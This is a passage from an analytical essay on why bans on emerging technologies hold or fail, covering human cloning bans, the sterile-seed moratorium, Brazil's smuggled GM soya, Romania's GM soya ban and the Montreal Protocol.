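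Congress tried again in 2001, after two groups announced that they would attempt to clone a person. This time the opponents of research cloning had allies on the left. Environmentalists and some feminists feared that rich parents would use the technique to design their children. A total ban sponsored by Representative Dave Weldon passed the House with 63 Democratic votes. In the Senate, the total ban and the narrower one each appeared to be a few votes short of a majority in the spring of 2002, and its leaders held no vote. The House passed Weldon's ban again in 2003, but the Senate did not take it up. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a chapter of a report by opponents of all human cloning, also records a 2007 vote on a narrow ban.

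| Year | Chamber | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Senate | End debate on a ban on both kinds of cloning | 42 | 54 |
| 2001 | House | Ban both kinds | 265 | 162 |
| 2003 | House | Ban reproductive cloning only | 174 | 231 |
| 2003 | House | Ban both kinds | 241 | 155 |
| 2007 | House | Ban reproductive cloning only | 204 | 213 |

The House rejected the narrow ban twice, although hardly anyone in Congress defended reproductive cloning. Much of the opposition came from people who thought the bill too weak. If scientists may create cloned embryos but may not put them in a womb, they have to destroy them or keep them frozen for ever, so critics called such proposals "clone-and-kill" bills. The argument about existing beneficiaries is based on what people would gain or lose, so it doesn't account for these critics, who stood to gain nothing from either kind of cloning.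 Yet they helped to defeat a ban whose costs, in the terms of Wilson's table, were spread as thinly as possible.

Some states passed the compromise that Congress could not. As of 2015, ten banned reproductive cloning but allowed research cloning, and seven banned both, according to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning*. The ten included California and Massachusetts, two centres of the biotechnology industry.

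### The treaty that became a declaration

The same dispute stopped the United Nations from adopting a treaty against reproductive cloning. France and Germany proposed the treaty in August 2001, and France's deputy ambassador, Yves Doutriaux, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that he expected consensus that autumn. When delegates met early in 2002, they agreed that reproductive cloning should be illegal, but some wanted the treaty to cover research cloning too (UN News, 2002).

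By the end of the year more than 30 countries, led by the United States, Spain and the Philippines, were refusing to support any ban that did not cover research cloning. According to Mantell, who reported the talks for SciDev.Net, they argued that it would be hard to stop people making cloned babies once laboratories could make cloned embryos, and that a narrower treaty would tacitly approve creating and destroying embryos for experiments. Britain, China, Japan, Belgium and others wanted a treaty that banned only reproductive cloning.

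Neither side could win. In November 2003, Iran moved on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference to put off the debate for two years, according to the official United Nations record, *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. Britain, China, Japan and Belgium voted for the delay, and the United States and Spain voted against it.

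A year later, diplomats gave up on a treaty and began drafting a non-binding declaration. The General Assembly adopted it in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It asks governments to outlaw human cloning insofar as it is "incompatible with human dignity". A government that thinks research cloning is compatible with human dignity can read this as permission.

Several countries that voted no firmly opposed cloning babies. When the UN's legal committee approved the text three weeks earlier, Britain's delegate called reproductive cloning an "abhorrent prospect", according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). Singapore's delegate complained that opponents of medical research had hijacked a unanimous concern. Votes did not always follow national law. Canada and Norway banned both kinds of cloning at home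 but still voted no in the Assembly. Germany voted yes but said that it was no day to celebrate.

Governments had economic as well as moral reasons for their positions. *Consideration at the United Nations of an International Prohibition* (2007) mentions the money to be made from cures and the wish of countries without the technology to limit those that had it. South Korea voted no while Hwang's results still looked genuine. But commercial interest doesn't explain every country's position. The United States led the campaign against research cloning despite its large biotechnology industry.

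UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, took up the question in 2008. Its working group recommended a treaty that year, reversed its position in 2009 and recommended a treaty again in 2010. Members still could not agree, and UNESCO dropped the matter in 2011. Langlois, who attended some of the meetings, reports that the outgoing chair of the expert committee thought consensus impossible because the real disagreement was about the status of the early embryo. Support for a ban on reproductive cloning was greater in 2015, but no practical progress followed.

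By then scientists had much less need for research cloning. A Japanese team led by Shinya Yamanaka had shown in 2006 that ordinary mouse cells could be turned into something like embryonic stem cells, and two teams did the same with human cells the next year. The method needs no eggs or embryos and is far simpler than cloning. Countries still didn't agree on a treaty at UNESCO in the following years, even though the research lobby had less reason to oppose one. This suggests that the moral dispute could block a treaty without much help from industry.

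### Why nobody has cloned a child

No cloned child has been confirmed in any country, with or without a ban, although many people expected one. In February 2001 a *Wired* cover story predicted that someone would clone a human within twelve months, and the head of a cattle-cloning company told its author that the procedure was "too bloody easy". In 2007 Brendan Tobin, who co-wrote a United Nations University report on cloning, told Inter Press Service that human clones were "absolutely inevitable".

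Before 2013, cloned human embryos nearly always stopped dividing within days, so for sixteen years after Dolly the bans forbade something close to impossible. Nobody had produced a healthy cloned monkey by the same method until Qiang Sun and Zhen Liu's group in China announced two in January 2018. The group's 80 or so cloned embryos led to six pregnancies and two live births.

The danger of cloning is closely connected to its difficulty. Four of the six monkey pregnancies failed, and a doctor who tried to clone people would have to find women willing to run that risk. Johnson and Williams report that a panel of the US National Academies recommended a legal ban on reproductive cloning in 2002 because of the danger to mother and fetus. The panel recommended reviewing the ban after five years, but only if there were strong new data on safety. According to Langlois, most people who defend cloning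 in principle agree that it would be unethical to attempt it now. This concern applies to a responsible doctor in any country, so it could explain why there are no human clones even where the law allows them.

But danger doesn't deter everyone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two babies whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists widely considered this reckless, and he went to prison. His example suggests that if cloning were as easy as editing an embryo, a cloned child might well exist.

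Moral revulsion explains why so many governments passed bans quickly. It doesn't explain as well why nobody broke them, since one capable team and one willing couple would have been enough. Opponents of cloning also had different reasons. President Bush's Council on Bioethics voted unanimously against reproductive cloning in 2002, but its members disagreed about whether the main problem was safety or one of several moral objections.

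Karpf gives a more convincing account of how disapproval might have worked. Cloning a person takes a laboratory, money, and a team. At an American university, the team would have had to lie to the board that reviews research on people and falsify annual reports, and everyone involved would have risked their career. Karpf also thinks private investors rarely fund basic research while the science is uncertain. The people who most wanted to clone a child mostly lacked the skill to do it.

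Abortion politics can explain only what happened to the laws. It helped prevent an American ban and a treaty, and their absence should have made a cloned child more likely.

Demand is harder to judge. Tobin thought that cloning might appeal to the tens of millions of infertile couples, but most of them have other options, such as in vitro fertilisation, donated sperm or donated eggs. Cloning would mainly help couples who cannot produce eggs or sperm and who refuse a donor. Their child would be the genetic twin of one parent. The Raelians' volunteers and the bereaved couple are evidence that some people wanted cloning anyway. But each birth would take so many embryos and failed pregnancies that a few customers would not have sustained a business. The low success rate probably also explains much of the low demand.

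Legal bans are probably not what prevented cloned children. According to BioEdge's *UN group calls for ban on cloned babies*, about 50 members of the United Nations had outlawed cloning by 2007 and another 140 had not. Doctors and patients can travel, as Clonaid's move to the Bahamas shows, so if bans were the obstacle, one would expect at least one serious attempt in a country without one. Mitalipov's laboratory in Oregon, one of the few in the world able to make a cloned human embryo, never tried to start a pregnancy, although neither state nor federal law prohibited cloning there.

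This comparison is weaker than it looks, because many of the 140 countries probably had no laboratory that could have done the work. In Oregon, scientists still faced the FDA's claim of authority, the ban on federal funding and their university's own rules. So a specific law against cloning evidently wasn't necessary, but people might not have held back without any restraints.

This is a serious problem for premise 3. The bans on reproductive cloning have held. But if difficulty, danger and professional rules would have kept the number of cloned children at zero anyway, the lack of incumbents did not cause that result, though it may have helped the bans to pass. It is still unknown whether a ban without opponents would survive a real attempt to break it, because no one able to succeed has tried.

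### Cloning since 2024

In January 2024 Chinese scientists reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years. Faulty placentas often kill clones, so the scientists replaced the part of the cloned embryo that forms the placenta with cells from an ordinary embryo. Futurism noted in 2026 that scientists had cloned primates from fetal cells, whereas Dolly was cloned from an adult cell. The technique that worked in monkeys might therefore not work for the usual candidates for human cloning, a dead child or a rich adult.

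The law has changed little. In 2025 the United States still had no federal statute against cloning people, and there was no treaty. But China tightened its law after He's experiment, and since 2021 its criminal code has punished implanting cloned or gene-edited human embryos.

Recent legislation has concentrated on gene editing. In July 2026 Japan's parliament passed a law to prevent the birth of gene-edited "designer babies", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). Two months later, Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) described Origin Genomics, a New York company that wants to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Reproductive cloning never had a backer with both a laboratory and a plausible medical purpose.

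Human cloning may soon have an unusual beneficiary. MIT Technology Review reported in 2026 that the founders of a start-up called R3 Bio wanted to create "brainless clones" of the human body, which could provide organs or even a replacement body. The company denies that it intends to create human clones. Silicon Canals lists the venture capitalist Tim Draper among R3 Bio's investors.

Legislators in the 1990s had little reason to consider clones without brains. The Feinstein-Kennedy bill covered only the transfer of a cloned embryo into a woman's womb, so it would not have applied to a body grown in an artificial womb. Canada's 2004 law would apply because it criminalizes creating a human clone by any technique or putting one into an artificial device.

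## Sterile seeds

Unlike reproductive cloning, sterile seeds had backers with laboratories, a patent and a plan for making money. In March 1998 two of them, the US Department of Agriculture and the Mississippi cotton seed company Delta and Pine Land, received US patent 5,723,765 for a method of producing sterile seed, but nobody has ever sold seed that works this way.

### How the patented system works

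A company that wants to sell a crop with sterile seeds needs the plants to stay fertile for several generations while it builds up its stock, and then to produce sterile seeds in the customer's field. In *Control of plant gene expression* (1998), the inventors Oliver, Quisenberry and colleagues proposed doing this with three added genes and a chemical trigger.

The lethal gene makes a protein that stops a plant cell from producing any other protein. The inventors preferred a version from soapwort. They attached it to a promoter (a stretch of DNA that switches a gene on) that works only in the last stage of a seed's development. They put a piece of blocking DNA between the two to keep the lethal gene off. The recombinase gene makes an enzyme that cuts out the blocking DNA. The repressor gene makes a protein that keeps the recombinase gene off, but the antibiotic tetracycline disables this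 protein.

1. The company grows plants containing all three genes. The repressor keeps the enzyme off, the lethal gene stays blocked, and the plants produce fertile seed for as many generations as the company likes.
2. Before selling the seed, the company treats it with tetracycline. The seed starts making the enzyme, which cuts out the blocking DNA and so connects the lethal gene to its promoter. The promoter is inactive at this stage, so the seed can still germinate.
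3. The farmer sows the seed, and the crop grows normally and sets grain.
4. Late in the grain's development the promoter comes on, and the lethal protein kills the embryo. The farmer can sell the grain but can't grow anything from it.

The inventors preferred to use the repressor gene as the blocking DNA. The enzyme then removes the repressor too, so nothing can switch the system back. In another version, which needs no chemical, the company crosses two fertile parent lines, one with the blocked lethal gene and the other with the recombinase gene, and their offspring inherit both.

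This was a design more than a finished product. In the early worked examples, the inventors assemble the parts for use in tobacco and cotton and describe sterile seed as the result they expect. They also foresaw that the promoter might "leak", or come on too early and kill the crop. In that case they would make many mutated promoters and look for a plant that reached maturity and then produced 75% dead seed. They would look for 75% because, when a plant with one copy of the lethal gene fertilises itself, a quarter of its seeds inherit no copy (½ × ½) and the rest die.

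The inventors wrote that sterility would prevent accidental reseeding, the escape of crops into the wild and the sprouting of stored grain. But according to ETC Group's *US Patent on New Genetic Technology Will Prevent Farmers from Saving Seed* (1998), the owners announced the patent as a way to stop farmers saving seed without permission. The patent covered plants of every species, including conventionally bred varieties.

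### The company pledges

Muscati's *Terminator Technology* describes a huge public backlash in 1998, led partly by advocates of farmers' rights who saw a threat to the thousands-of-years-old custom of saving seed to replant. Critics directed most of their anger at Monsanto, which already sold engineered crops and had announced plans that spring to merge with Delta and Pine Land.

The British company Zeneca was the first to back away from sterile seeds. In a February 1999 letter, quoted in GM Watch's *Syngenta breaks promise on development of "Terminator" genetically modified plants*, its research director wrote that the company was not developing any system to stop farmers growing second-generation seed. In June the company, by then AstraZeneca, told the Convention on Biological Diversity that it would not sell sterile seeds.

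Monsanto had promised in April to wait for an independent review. On 4 October, Shapiro (1999), in *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro*, went further and promised the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, a charity that funds crop research in poor countries, that Monsanto would not commercialise seed sterility. The company gave up little by making this promise. Shapiro pointed out that Monsanto did not yet own any such technology, that Delta and Pine Land's version was at least five years from sale, and that it might never work commercially. He also kept open the alternative of switching off only the added trait, such as insect resistance, which would leave the grain fertile and on which Monsanto held patents.

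Delta and Pine Land made no promise of this kind. In November 1999 it and the Department of Agriculture obtained another patent, *Control of plant gene expression* (Oliver, Quisenberry and colleagues, 1999). In January 2000 a spokesman, Harry Collins, said that the company had "never really slowed down" and was on target to commercialise the system. He was quoted in *Suicide Seeds on the Fast Track* (2000), a news release from RAFI, the Canada-based group that led the campaign and later renamed itself the ETC Group. RAFI also thought the other companies' pledges almost worthless, because Monsanto and AstraZeneca had both announced mergers soon after making them.

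### From "green light" to moratorium

In June 1999, scientific advisers to the Convention on Biological Diversity noted in *SBSTTA 4 Recommendation IV/5* that nobody had planted sterile seeds, even in a research trial, and that sales were unlikely in the near future. They advised governments not to approve field tests until scientific data could justify them, or sales until controlled studies had examined the effects on ecology, society, food security and health.

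Norway, India, Ecuador, Côte d'Ivoire and others had wanted a moratorium, and campaigners were furious at the result. ETC Group's *Biodiversity Convention's Terminator Decision Fails Biodiversity and Fails Farmers* (1999) called it a green light for sales. The group objected in particular to a passage on national bans that reminded governments of their duties under other treaties, which it read as a threat of trade sanctions.

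In May 2000 the convention's members adopted Decision V/5. Its paragraph on trials and sales repeats the advisers' text word for word, but the decision omits the passage on national bans. This time the conservation journal Oryx reported in *Convention on Biological Diversity COP V* (2000) that the members had called for a moratorium, and the campaigners who had denounced the wording were soon defending it under that name. The text is still only a recommendation that sets conditions for approving the seeds and carries no penalties, but it came to count as a ban because governments and campaigners kept treating it as one.

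The decision did not cover the United States, where the patent's owners were based, because the country had never joined the convention. Delta and Pine Land could have planted trials in Mississippi without any member government's consent.

India went beyond the recommendation and passed a law in 2001. *Section 29(3) in The Protection Of Plant Varieties And Farmers’ Rights Act* (Indian Kanoon, 2001) denies registration to any plant variety containing "terminator technology". Registration gives a breeder exclusive rights over a variety. The section does not mention sale, and breeders have less need for exclusive rights over a variety that customers cannot reproduce, so this was a weaker measure than the "ban" that campaigners celebrated. The government also took four years to bring the Act into force, according to GM Watch's *Terminator technology banned in India* (2005). The Act's guarantee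 that farmers could save and exchange unbranded seed was probably more useful to them.

### Curitiba

ETC Group's *Monsanto May Commercialize Terminator* (2006) reports that Monsanto narrowed its pledge in February 2006. The company suggested that it might use sterile seeds in non-food crops, and it did not rule out other uses later. More than 300 organisations responded by calling for a global ban.

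The convention's members met the next month in Curitiba, Brazil. Australia, Canada and New Zealand argued that the moratorium held back research and proposed that governments approve field trials case by case. The US government and several biotechnology companies supported them. Decision V/5 already allowed trials, but only once there were data to justify them. Under the proposal, a government could probably have approved an individual trial without waiting for those data.

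The opponents were numerous and well organised. GM Watch's *Terminator Seeds Suffer Defeat at Global Conference* (2006) collects press reports and campaigners' statements from the meeting. Vía Campesina, an international movement of small farmers, demonstrated almost daily. Nearly a thousand rural activists had occupied a test field of genetically engineered soya belonging to Syngenta, the company formed from the farm divisions of AstraZeneca and Novartis. The European Parliament had backed restrictions by 419 votes to 15, and the Latin American and Caribbean governments had agreed to keep the moratorium.

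A working group rejected the proposal. In *COP 8 Decision VIII/23*, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity reaffirmed Decision V/5 without a clause on case-by-case approval, and encouraged governments to respect farmers' rights to preserve seed under traditional cultivation.

### Who had a stake

Farmers had never planted sterile seeds, so none lost a harvest or income when governments restricted the technology. It did have many prospective beneficiaries. ETC Group's *Terminator Terminated?* (1999) counted more than a dozen companies and public institutes holding at least 31 patents on seed sterility.

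Farmers who save seed defended an existing practice. Campaigners said that 1.4 billion people depended on saved seed. *Intellectual Property*, published by the US National Academies, explains that many small growers can't afford to buy seed every year, and that in parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas the fertility of grain has a deep spiritual meaning. The ETC Group estimated that sterile seeds would raise the annual cost of growing soya in Argentina by $276 million and wheat in Pakistan by $191 million. These are a campaign group's figures and may well be too high.

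Seed savers who never wanted newer varieties had nothing to lose from sterile seeds, since they could have gone on replanting their old ones. But if companies had sold their best new varieties only in sterile form, farmers who wanted those varieties would have had to pay for seed every year. The loss depended on how widely companies used the system, which nobody could know in 1999.

Hundreds of millions of scattered farmers each had a small stake in the issue, so by Olson's reasoning they should have stayed quiet. Existing organisations, including Vía Campesina, Brazil's Landless Rural Workers' Movement, Greenpeace and RAFI, helped them oppose sterile seeds. Medical charities played a similar part in defending research cloning.

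The seed savers were a constituency in the full sense, because they knew their stake and protested to protect it. Premise 2 therefore applies to sterile seeds in reverse, since the people with a present stake fought hard for the ban.

### The attempts in Brazil

Brazil's Congress outlawed sterile seeds in 2005, in the same law that legalised engineered soya. Members linked to large-scale farming tried repeatedly to relax the ban. Branford (2015) wrote that if they succeeded, Brazil would become the first country to legislate in favour of growing deliberately sterile plants commercially.

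| Year | Body | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Convention on Biological Diversity | Field trials approved case by case | Rejected |
| 2007 | Brazil's Chamber of Deputies | Sterile seed for plants that make drugs or industrial substances | Still no floor vote by mid-2013 |
| 2013 | Brazil's Senate | The same, and sterility as an approved safety measure | Shelved in December 2022 |
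| 2015 | Brazil's Chamber of Deputies | Sterility in plants used only for medicine or industrial processes | Still waiting for a committee in August 2019 |

Inf'OGM, a French news service on engineered crops, describes how the 2007 bill was sent from committee to committee. The Senate bill also stalled. Its official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei do Senado n° 16, de 2013* (2013), lists eight senators assigned in turn to report on it. The Senate shelved it in 2018, revived it in 2019, and shelved it permanently in 2022, at the end of the legislature.

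The Senate bill's safety clause was broader than its medical one. It could have allowed a sterile food crop such as soya if Brazil's biosafety commission had approved sterility as a way of containing the engineered plant.

The farm caucus in Congress, known as the FPA, supported the 2015 bill. The FPA's *Resumo Executivo* lists possible uses such as plants that produce hormones, antibodies or plastics, but it doesn't list stopping farmers from replanting their soya. It also mentions sugar cane that doesn't flower, because flowering takes energy that could go into sugar.

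### Why nobody sold the seeds

Sterile seeds were easy to give up because no one was using them yet. Monsanto's pledge in 1999 closed no product line and disappointed no customer. If cotton growers had already been buying the seed, the same pledge would have reduced sales and perhaps provoked complaints. But Monsanto still needed a reason to make the pledge, and there are at least three alternatives to the explanation that no one yet benefited from the seeds. These explanations lead to different predictions about who would later try to lift the moratorium, and for what purpose.

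Perhaps companies didn't press harder for sterile seeds because they had adequate substitutes. Grain from hybrid maize grows unevenly when farmers replant it, so most of them buy new seed anyway. In countries that enforce patents on plants, companies can also sue people who replant protected varieties, or have buyers sign contracts not to. If this explanation is right, companies should have pressed hardest for sterility where the substitutes work badly, such as wheat and soya in countries with weak enforcement. If the estimates for Argentina and Pakistan are anywhere near right, those markets were worth a lot of money. Yet none of the Brazilian bills openly proposed sterile soya as a way to stop farmers replanting it. Substitutes may explain why American maize breeders showed little interest, but they don't explain the lack of such a proposal in Brazil.

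Another possibility is that the system did not work well enough. If so, companies would probably have sought approval for field trials before approval for sales, at about the time they expected to be ready. The Curitiba proposal fits, since it concerned trials and came about a year and a half after the earliest date Shapiro had given for a product. But a moratorium on trials also keeps a technology unproven, so the two explanations are hard to separate in countries that followed Decision V/5.

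The United States is a more informative case because it was outside the convention. Delta and Pine Land said in 2000 that it was on target to sell sterile seeds, but it still had none to sell when Monsanto bought it in 2007. The treaty can't explain that, but technical difficulty or reluctance to sell a notorious product could. The 1998 patent had expired by March 2015, 17 years after it was granted, so any company has since been free to copy the design.

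Monsanto may also have been protecting its reputation and its other engineered crops. *Genetically Modified Crops* lists disavowing sterile seeds, along with labelling, among the steps Monsanto could take to improve acceptance of plant biotechnology. Down To Earth's *Going slow on terminators* (1999) reported that some experts thought the company feared American farmers would go back to ordinary seed while Europeans were resisting engineered food. Shapiro cited the views of Monsanto's "very important grower constituency".

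If this explanation is right, the company should have avoided food crops while the public was hostile and tested opinion in less visible ways. That is roughly what happened. Its 2006 pledge left room for non-food crops. GM Watch's *Monsanto promotes Terminator seed technology* reports that the International Seed Federation, a trade body, published a paper in favour of the technology with a Monsanto employee among its authors. The Brazilian bills mostly concerned medical and industrial plants. However, politicians who expected to lose on food crops would also have asked for these uses first, so the bills are weak evidence about any company's motives.

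I think concern for reputation best explains the pledges, if only because of their timing. All of them came at the height of the campaign against the seeds and before Decision V/5, so the treaty cannot have prompted them. Monsanto was an existing beneficiary of engineered crops, and it gave up a future product to protect the ones it was already selling, which Premise 2 doesn't account for.

Premise 3 is therefore about half right for sterile seeds. The lack of users made it easier for companies to retreat, but they had a reason to retreat because sterile seeds threatened people who already saved their own seeds.

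### Sterility as a safety measure

The moratorium outlasted the patent. The convention's members had still not withdrawn Decision V/5 when they closed their sixteenth meeting in Rome in February 2025. In Brazil, the 2005 prohibition stayed in place after the Senate bill ended. The most serious argument for loosening these restrictions is that sterility could keep engineered genes from spreading to wild plants and other farmers' crops.

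The argument that sterile seeds could limit the spread of genes is as old as the patent, and Decision V/5 asks governments to study it. According to IISD, which reports on United Nations negotiations, the plant scientist Richard Jefferson told the convention's advisers in 1999 that the seeds might have some merit for this purpose. But he listed unsolved problems, including the toxicity of the chemical trigger and the possible spread of the sterility itself. At Curitiba the industry said it needed the technology to contain engineered trees, according to WRM's *UN Convention on Biological Diversity important decision on GE trees*. Benedikt Haerlin of Greenpeace replied that nobody should release a plant that has to be sterile to be safe.

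The patented mechanism would contain the engineered genes imperfectly. Pollen from a treated crop carries the active lethal gene. If it fertilises a neighbour's plants, the resulting seeds die and the engineered genes spread no further. Sterility therefore could not pass from field to field for generations, as some campaigners feared it would. But any seed the tetracycline missed would grow into a fertile plant, whose pollen could still spread the genes.

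Even if containment worked, a neighbour who saved seed would find that some of it failed to sprout, although he had never bought a sterile variety. The safety argument could win sterile seeds new supporters among people who worry about engineered genes, but these losses would give seed savers another reason to oppose them.

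## Restrictions on technologies already in use

On the strict reading of premise 3, no restriction holds once people already gain from a technology, so a single clear exception would refute it. Romania is one, because it ended cultivation of engineered soya, which had covered two thirds of its soya land. The treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals is another. But users kept the technology despite Brazil's ban on engineered soya and the American law against TikTok.

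### Brazil's smuggled soya

In the 1990s Monsanto began selling soya engineered to survive glyphosate, a weedkiller it sells as Roundup. A farmer can spray the whole field once and kill the weeds without harming the crop. Brazil's biosafety commission approved the soya in September 1998, but a consumer group, IDEC, went to court, and in December the court banned commercial planting. The main objection was that nobody had done the environmental impact assessment required by law, according to *The institutional and legal environment for GM soy in Brazil* (Franke, Greco and colleagues, 2009).

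Argentina had released the same soya in 1996. Thiago Van Hoogstraten, who led a farmers' union in the southern district of Julio de Castilhos, told Reuters that local farmers had heard about good yields in Argentina, so a group of them went there and brought back seed to test. By September 2003, when the Pakistani newspaper Dawn published his account, the seed covered practically all of the district's 66,000 hectares of soya. Across the state of Rio Grande do Sul, farmers had planted an estimated 80% of the crop with soya smuggled from Argentina.

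Because the crop was illegal, nobody could measure its area precisely. Franke and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% of Brazil's soya area was engineered in 2001. *Annual Agricultural Biotechnology Report* (Silva, 2005), written for the US Department of Agriculture, gives a lower share of 15–20% for the 2004–05 season, which was still about 5 million hectares.

Julio de Castilhos was one of the first districts to plant the soya, in about 1997, so few Brazilian farmers can have had it when the court acted in 1998. The ban was therefore almost an anticipatory restriction. It failed because farmers became beneficiaries anyway. They could buy the seed in a neighbouring country and save seed from each harvest for the next season. The result was much like that of regulatory entrepreneurship, except that the farmers acted on their own and paid Monsanto nothing.

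The soya industry was divided over engineered seed. The governments of Paraná, Santa Catarina and Rio Grande do Sul all tried to keep engineered crops out. The main agribusiness groups in Paraná agreed with this policy because they feared losing exports to the European Union, their most important market. Growers in Rio Grande do Sul opposed it because they feared falling behind Argentina and the United States.

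President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office in 2003, and his party had long been allied with environmentalists. In June his chief of staff promised to uphold the ban. But enforcing it would have meant destroying the crops, which could have led to large claims for compensation. *Hard Realities* (Rohter, 2003) reports that in September the government announced it would allow planting, reversed that decision and then reinstated it, all within about 36 hours. Lula was in New York, so the vice president, José Alencar, had to sign the decree, which he did after first objecting that it went against existing law.

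Many small farmers affiliated with the landless movement had planted the smuggled seed, even though the movement was campaigning for a Brazil without engineered crops and also opposed sterile seeds. The farmers argued that the smuggled seed cut their costs and that a continued ban would bankrupt them.

The temporary decree barred farmers from planting the soya near nature reserves or taking the seed across state lines, and required them to accept liability for any damage to the environment or to consumers' health. The government then legalised the crop one harvest at a time until Congress passed a permanent law.

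### Two seeds in one law

The Biosafety Law of March 2005 legalised herbicide-tolerant soya, prohibited sterile seeds and made human cloning a crime punishable by two to five years in prison. At first sight this matches premise 3, because Congress banned the two technologies that nobody used and allowed the one that farmers were already using on millions of hectares.

The provisions on the two seeds are the closest comparison available between a technology with incumbents and one without, because the same legislators voted on both at the same time, Monsanto had an interest in both, and many of the same campaigners opposed both.

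| | Herbicide-tolerant soya | Sterile seeds |
|---|---|---|
| What the law did | Allowed companies to sell registered seed and farmers to plant seed they had saved for the 2004–05 crop | Banned use, sale, registration, patenting and licensing, with one to four years in prison |
| Use in Brazil in 2005 | About 5 million hectares | None |
| Main gain from allowing it | Lower costs for growers, royalties for Monsanto | Yearly seed sales for companies |
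| Effect on farmers who save seed | They could replant it | They would have to buy new seed |
| Availability elsewhere | On sale in Argentina | No product on sale |

The two technologies differed in their effect on farmers as well as in their number of users. A farmer replanting smuggled soya gained from both provisions, since one legalised his crop and the other protected his ability to save seed. Farmers' influence could therefore explain the whole law, even if it made no difference that one technology was already in use and the other was not.

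The law's treatment of other engineered crops supports this explanation. The law also confirmed the biosafety commission's power to approve new varieties, including maize, although Brazil had not approved any engineered maize for planting in 2005. By October 2009 the commission had approved eleven types. Congress evidently singled out the crop that would have made farmers buy seed every year, rather than objecting to every engineered crop without established growers.

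The ban on sterile seeds was also easier to enforce. One smuggled bag of herbicide-tolerant soya could supply a district within a few years, because each harvest produced more seed. Anyone who smuggled sterile seed would have had to do it again every season.

To get farmers to pay for soya that they could replant, Monsanto arranged for the mills to collect a royalty when farmers delivered their harvest. For the first season, growers who declared that their soya was engineered paid 1% of its price, and those who did not paid 3% if the mill found out. The mills could check with a quick test strip. This let Monsanto earn money from saved seed without making it sterile, which may be one reason no Brazilian bill openly proposed sterile soya as a way to stop replanting.

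Engineered soya spread quickly in Brazil after legalisation. It covered an estimated 66% of the country's soya area in 2007 and made up 88.8% of production in 2012, according to Ortiz's *A Decade of Legal GM Soy in Brazil*.

### Romania and the European Union

Romanian farmers began planting the same kind of soya in 1999, with their government's permission. Antofie and Sand-Sava (2022), in *Genetically Modified Crops in Romania before and after the Accession*, report that by 2005 it covered 87,500 of the country's 130,000 hectares of soya, or 67%. This was a much larger share than in Brazil as a whole. EuropaBio, the European biotechnology industry's association, claimed that the crop had raised growers' yields by 31% on average and reduced their costs.

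But Romania wanted to join the European Union, which had approved the soya for food and animal feed but not for cultivation. Early in 2006 the government announced that it would ban the crop from 1 January 2007, the day it was due to join. EuropaBio objected that European buyers would go on importing the same soya from Brazil, Canada and the United States, so the ban would only put Romanian farmers at a disadvantage. FoodNavigator's *Romanian GM ban slammed by biotech industry* reported the dispute at the time.

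The ban went ahead. Antofie and Sand-Sava criticise the government for not negotiating a transition period, and put the growers' total losses at about €500 million. They also report that the crop had earned farmers only $60.7 million in extra net income over seven years, so the loss estimate seems too high unless it covers many years or includes indirect losses.

Some farmers disobeyed. In 2007 inspectors found 27 illegal growers with a total of 408 hectares, less than half a percent of the area in 2005. Later enforcement was weaker. The state had spent about $70,000 on equipment to detect engineered crops, but the agriculture ministry requested no tests of soya or maize in 2011 or 2012, according to *Scale of illegal GM cultivation in Romania lacks scrutiny* (Odobescu, 2013).

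Odobescu also found that soya yields were higher in 2011 than in 2006, when engineered soya was still legal. The British agricultural economist Graham Brookes, who had studied the crop in Romania, thought conventional seed could not outperform engineered seed, which suggests that some farmers were still planting engineered soya. But two years of yields are weak evidence, because good weather or better farming might explain the difference. The ban has held in that nobody openly grows the crop, but it is unclear how completely farmers obeyed it.

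In a report for the US Department of Agriculture, *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, Dobrescu (2025) describes some Romanian farmers as "nostalgic" for the time when they could plant engineered soya. The EU still allows its farmers to grow only one engineered crop, a type of maize, and Romanian farmers stopped planting it in 2015 because of the rules on separating, tracing and selling it. Romania imports soya for its livestock, and in 2024 over 62% of its imported beans and meal came from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, which mostly grow engineered varieties.

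Growers lost a crop, but livestock farmers could still buy the same product from abroad. If the government had proposed the ban on its own merits, its effect on two thirds of the soya area would have been a strong argument against it. But the ban was a condition of EU membership, which mattered far more to most Romanians than soya did.

Romania and Brazil differed in their incentives for a ban and in how easily they could enforce one, not in how many farmers depended on the crop. Brazil exported $9.5 billion of soya and soya products in 2005, and nobody was offering it anything comparable in return for keeping the ban. Romania's crop was legal, and the authorities could remove its registered varieties from the official catalogue, whereas the Brazilian authorities would have had to find and destroy seed that farmers had been hiding and sharing for years.

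### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In the upper atmosphere, CFCs destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, restricted an industry whose products were in homes and workplaces around the world.

Eighteen companies made most of the world's CFCs in the early 1980s, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter, according to an article quoted in the forum post *What does it take to ban a thing?*. By Olson's reasoning, so few firms should have been able to organise a strong defence, and American business did oppose a ban until 1986. But CFCs brought in only 3% of DuPont's sales. A small industry is also easier to bargain with, and in the article's account, the other producers followed once DuPont agreed to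 a ban.

DuPont stopped opposing a ban on CFCs in 1986, when it had developed alternative chemicals. The American government, which had largely reflected its industry's opposition, then led the push for a ban. European governments resisted until their own companies, such as the British firm ICI, also had substitutes. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, which gave American companies an early reason to look for alternatives. DuPont could expect to gain from a wider ban because it would be able to sell its alternatives in Europe.

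An earlier restriction had therefore helped to produce the substitutes that later helped bring about the treaty. A reader of the forum post added that chemists had already calculated that workable alternatives must exist, and that the remaining difficulty was making them in quantity. If so, companies mainly needed time and some assurance that customers would have to switch.

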